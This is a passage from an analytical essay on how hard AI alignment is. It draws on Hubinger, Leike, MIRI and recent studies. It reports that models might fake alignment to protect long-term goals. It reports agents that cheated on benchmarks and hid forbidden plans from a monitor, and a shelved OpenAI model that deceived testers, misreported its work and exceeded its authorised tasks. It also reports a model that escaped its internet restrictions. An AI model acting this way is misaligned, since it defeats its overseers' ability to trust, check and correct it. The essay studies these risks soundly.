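One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has since weakened. He guessed in 2023 that companies would come to rely more on training that rewards outcomes, and this is now Hubinger's main worry. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a model trained on long tasks in the world, such as running a business, could develop long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to act aligned during training, to keep its trainers from changing those goals. In late 2025, he thought companies had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

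At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this danger a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to the danger that reinforcement learning would bring out misaligned characters the model had learned from text, and 5–10% to misalignment from learning to predict text, an estimate he has since lowered. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would be catastrophic was between 32% and 43%. These figures are much closer to the steep part of the logistic curve than to its flat lower end, but they aren't a P(doom), because they leave out the problem of overseeing systems that people can't check, and because a serious problem might still have a solution.

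He also offers a test for placing a world on Olah's scale of difficulty. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment is "trivial" or about as hard as making steam engines safe. He thinks we can do that, though we could still fail. He worries that researchers have little evidence that alignment isn't as hard as the Apollo programme, because they haven't yet encountered the hardest parts.

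*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the 2026 attempt to measure that scale in person-years, guessed that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Its middle estimate of the effort so far is 10,000 person-years, which implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000. That is a few times the effort that went into steam engine safety but a small fraction of Apollo's. Rocketry had received about as much effort by 1950 as AI safety has so far. A Moon landing still looked generations away then, and the post considers AI safety further along than that. Its guess of 10% rests mostly on progress in the last five years. A commenter objected that researchers now get more done in a year than nineteenth-century researchers did. The reply was that the estimate already allowed for this because it rested on such recent progress.

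Automated researchers could supply many of the missing person-years if they could do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users to flatter them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. A separate evaluator rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

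The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 people with experience in AI safety also proposed ideas, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

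In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The data brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment was a small version of the plan to have each aligned model help align its successor.

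"Mitigated" doesn't mean solved here, since the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores in test runs on flattery. Chen and colleagues also limit their claims to failures that people can already measure. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered, and failures that appear only during days of work would take many long experiments to study. The team worries that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

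The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Hubinger says people must keep working on the hard parts of alignment partly because the automated researcher itself must be aligned.

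This evidence should move a pessimist only a little, because she might have expected the same result in a hard world. Suppose she thought agents had a 90% chance of reducing all ten failures in an intermediate world and a 60% chance in a hard one. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies her odds on the intermediate world by 1.5, which would raise a 10% credence in it to 14%. A similar success on tasks where people can't check the answers would be much stronger evidence, but researchers have made little progress there. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects work on systems people can't understand to feel like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

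Even researchers who think that alignment is going fairly well say this. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which describes parts of alignment as easier than feared, Leike says that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects a lot to break down once they are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* questions whether even today's models are well aligned. It says they seem to aim at apparent rather than actual success, and hardly seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. If that is right, some of the difficulty Hubinger expects later is already here.

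OpenAI's experience in September 2026 fits that darker view, at least in part. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model persist when a task becomes difficult and keeping it from taking unauthorised action.

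OpenAI designed the model for long tasks with little human help, which is close to the kind of training Hubinger warned about. But OpenAI hasn't established what caused the deceptive behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate, keep the same base model for future versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

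Engineers found this misbehaviour with ordinary tests, so by Hubinger's criterion it is still the easier kind of problem. OpenAI held the model back, but this more capable model was worse in this respect than the one before it, and OpenAI couldn't fix the problem in time for the release. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a different model got around its internet restrictions during training. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In a report on misalignment, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

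A pessimist can reasonably take all this as evidence that a hard world is still likely, but not as a reason to be certain. In the earlier comparison, one bit of hard-world work gained more probability points than one bit of intermediate-world work only if she was more than 99.4% sure of the hard world. Most of the evidence on either side concerns systems that people can still supervise, and it can't justify that much confidence.

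### Making the world easier

Instead of trying to raise a very small chance of survival in a hard world, MIRI chose to try to make the world easier. In 2023, it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, with a smaller research programme. Its chief executive said that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction, but that ChatGPT had started a wider public discussion of the danger, which provided "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act.

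MIRI wants major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it much better and can keep it out of dangerous hands. Such a halt wouldn't make the technical problem simpler, but p also depends on how much time there is to solve it. If the 2026 estimate is about right, 40,000 to 90,000 person-years of work remain, which would take a steady field of 2,000 researchers 20 to 45 years. Humanity might well not have that long without a halt, but a halt of several decades might give it enough time.

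Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers of today's ability should attempt the problem even then. They would use the time to make people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to these more capable people. One reader of MIRI's announcement asked whether some people should start building the field of intelligence enhancement now, so that it would be ready for a pause. Another thought the technology was decades away, while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. The plan needs a halt, a new technology and then a solution to alignment, so its chance of success is a product of several uncertain probabilities, as it was with the convenient assumptions. MIRI presents these steps as goals, though, and doesn't claim that they are likely.

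The shift can also be seen as taking advantage of a good surprise. In 2022, Yudkowsky didn't think persuading people to listen was the main problem. When the public started paying attention, MIRI had already spent about two decades explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous, and could use that work for a new purpose.

One critic of the shift predicted that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but discourage people from doing technical research. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that this discouragement lowered the log odds of survival in the intermediate world by a tenth of a bit. The pessimist's overall probability of survival would fall by 0.17 percentage points. To make up for this, a campaign that would raise the probability of survival in the hard world to 50% would need more than about a 0.4% chance of success.

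It is hard to tell whether MIRI's chance is higher than that. An employee, speaking personally, said that the organisation tries many unusual projects that each have a small chance of working. The employee called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing, and called the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares a clear success. The employee also thought that MIRI's internal estimates of a project's chances were fairly accurate. When a reader asked how MIRI knew which projects had succeeded, the employee gave only personal impressions.

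Engadget reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies MIRI wants to restrain, were calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. These proposals fall well short of an international halt. A voluntary slowdown would also leave companies that didn't join free to carry on, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2022 about Facebook's laboratory. An agreement between governments would avoid this only if they could also stop laboratories in countries that hadn't signed it.
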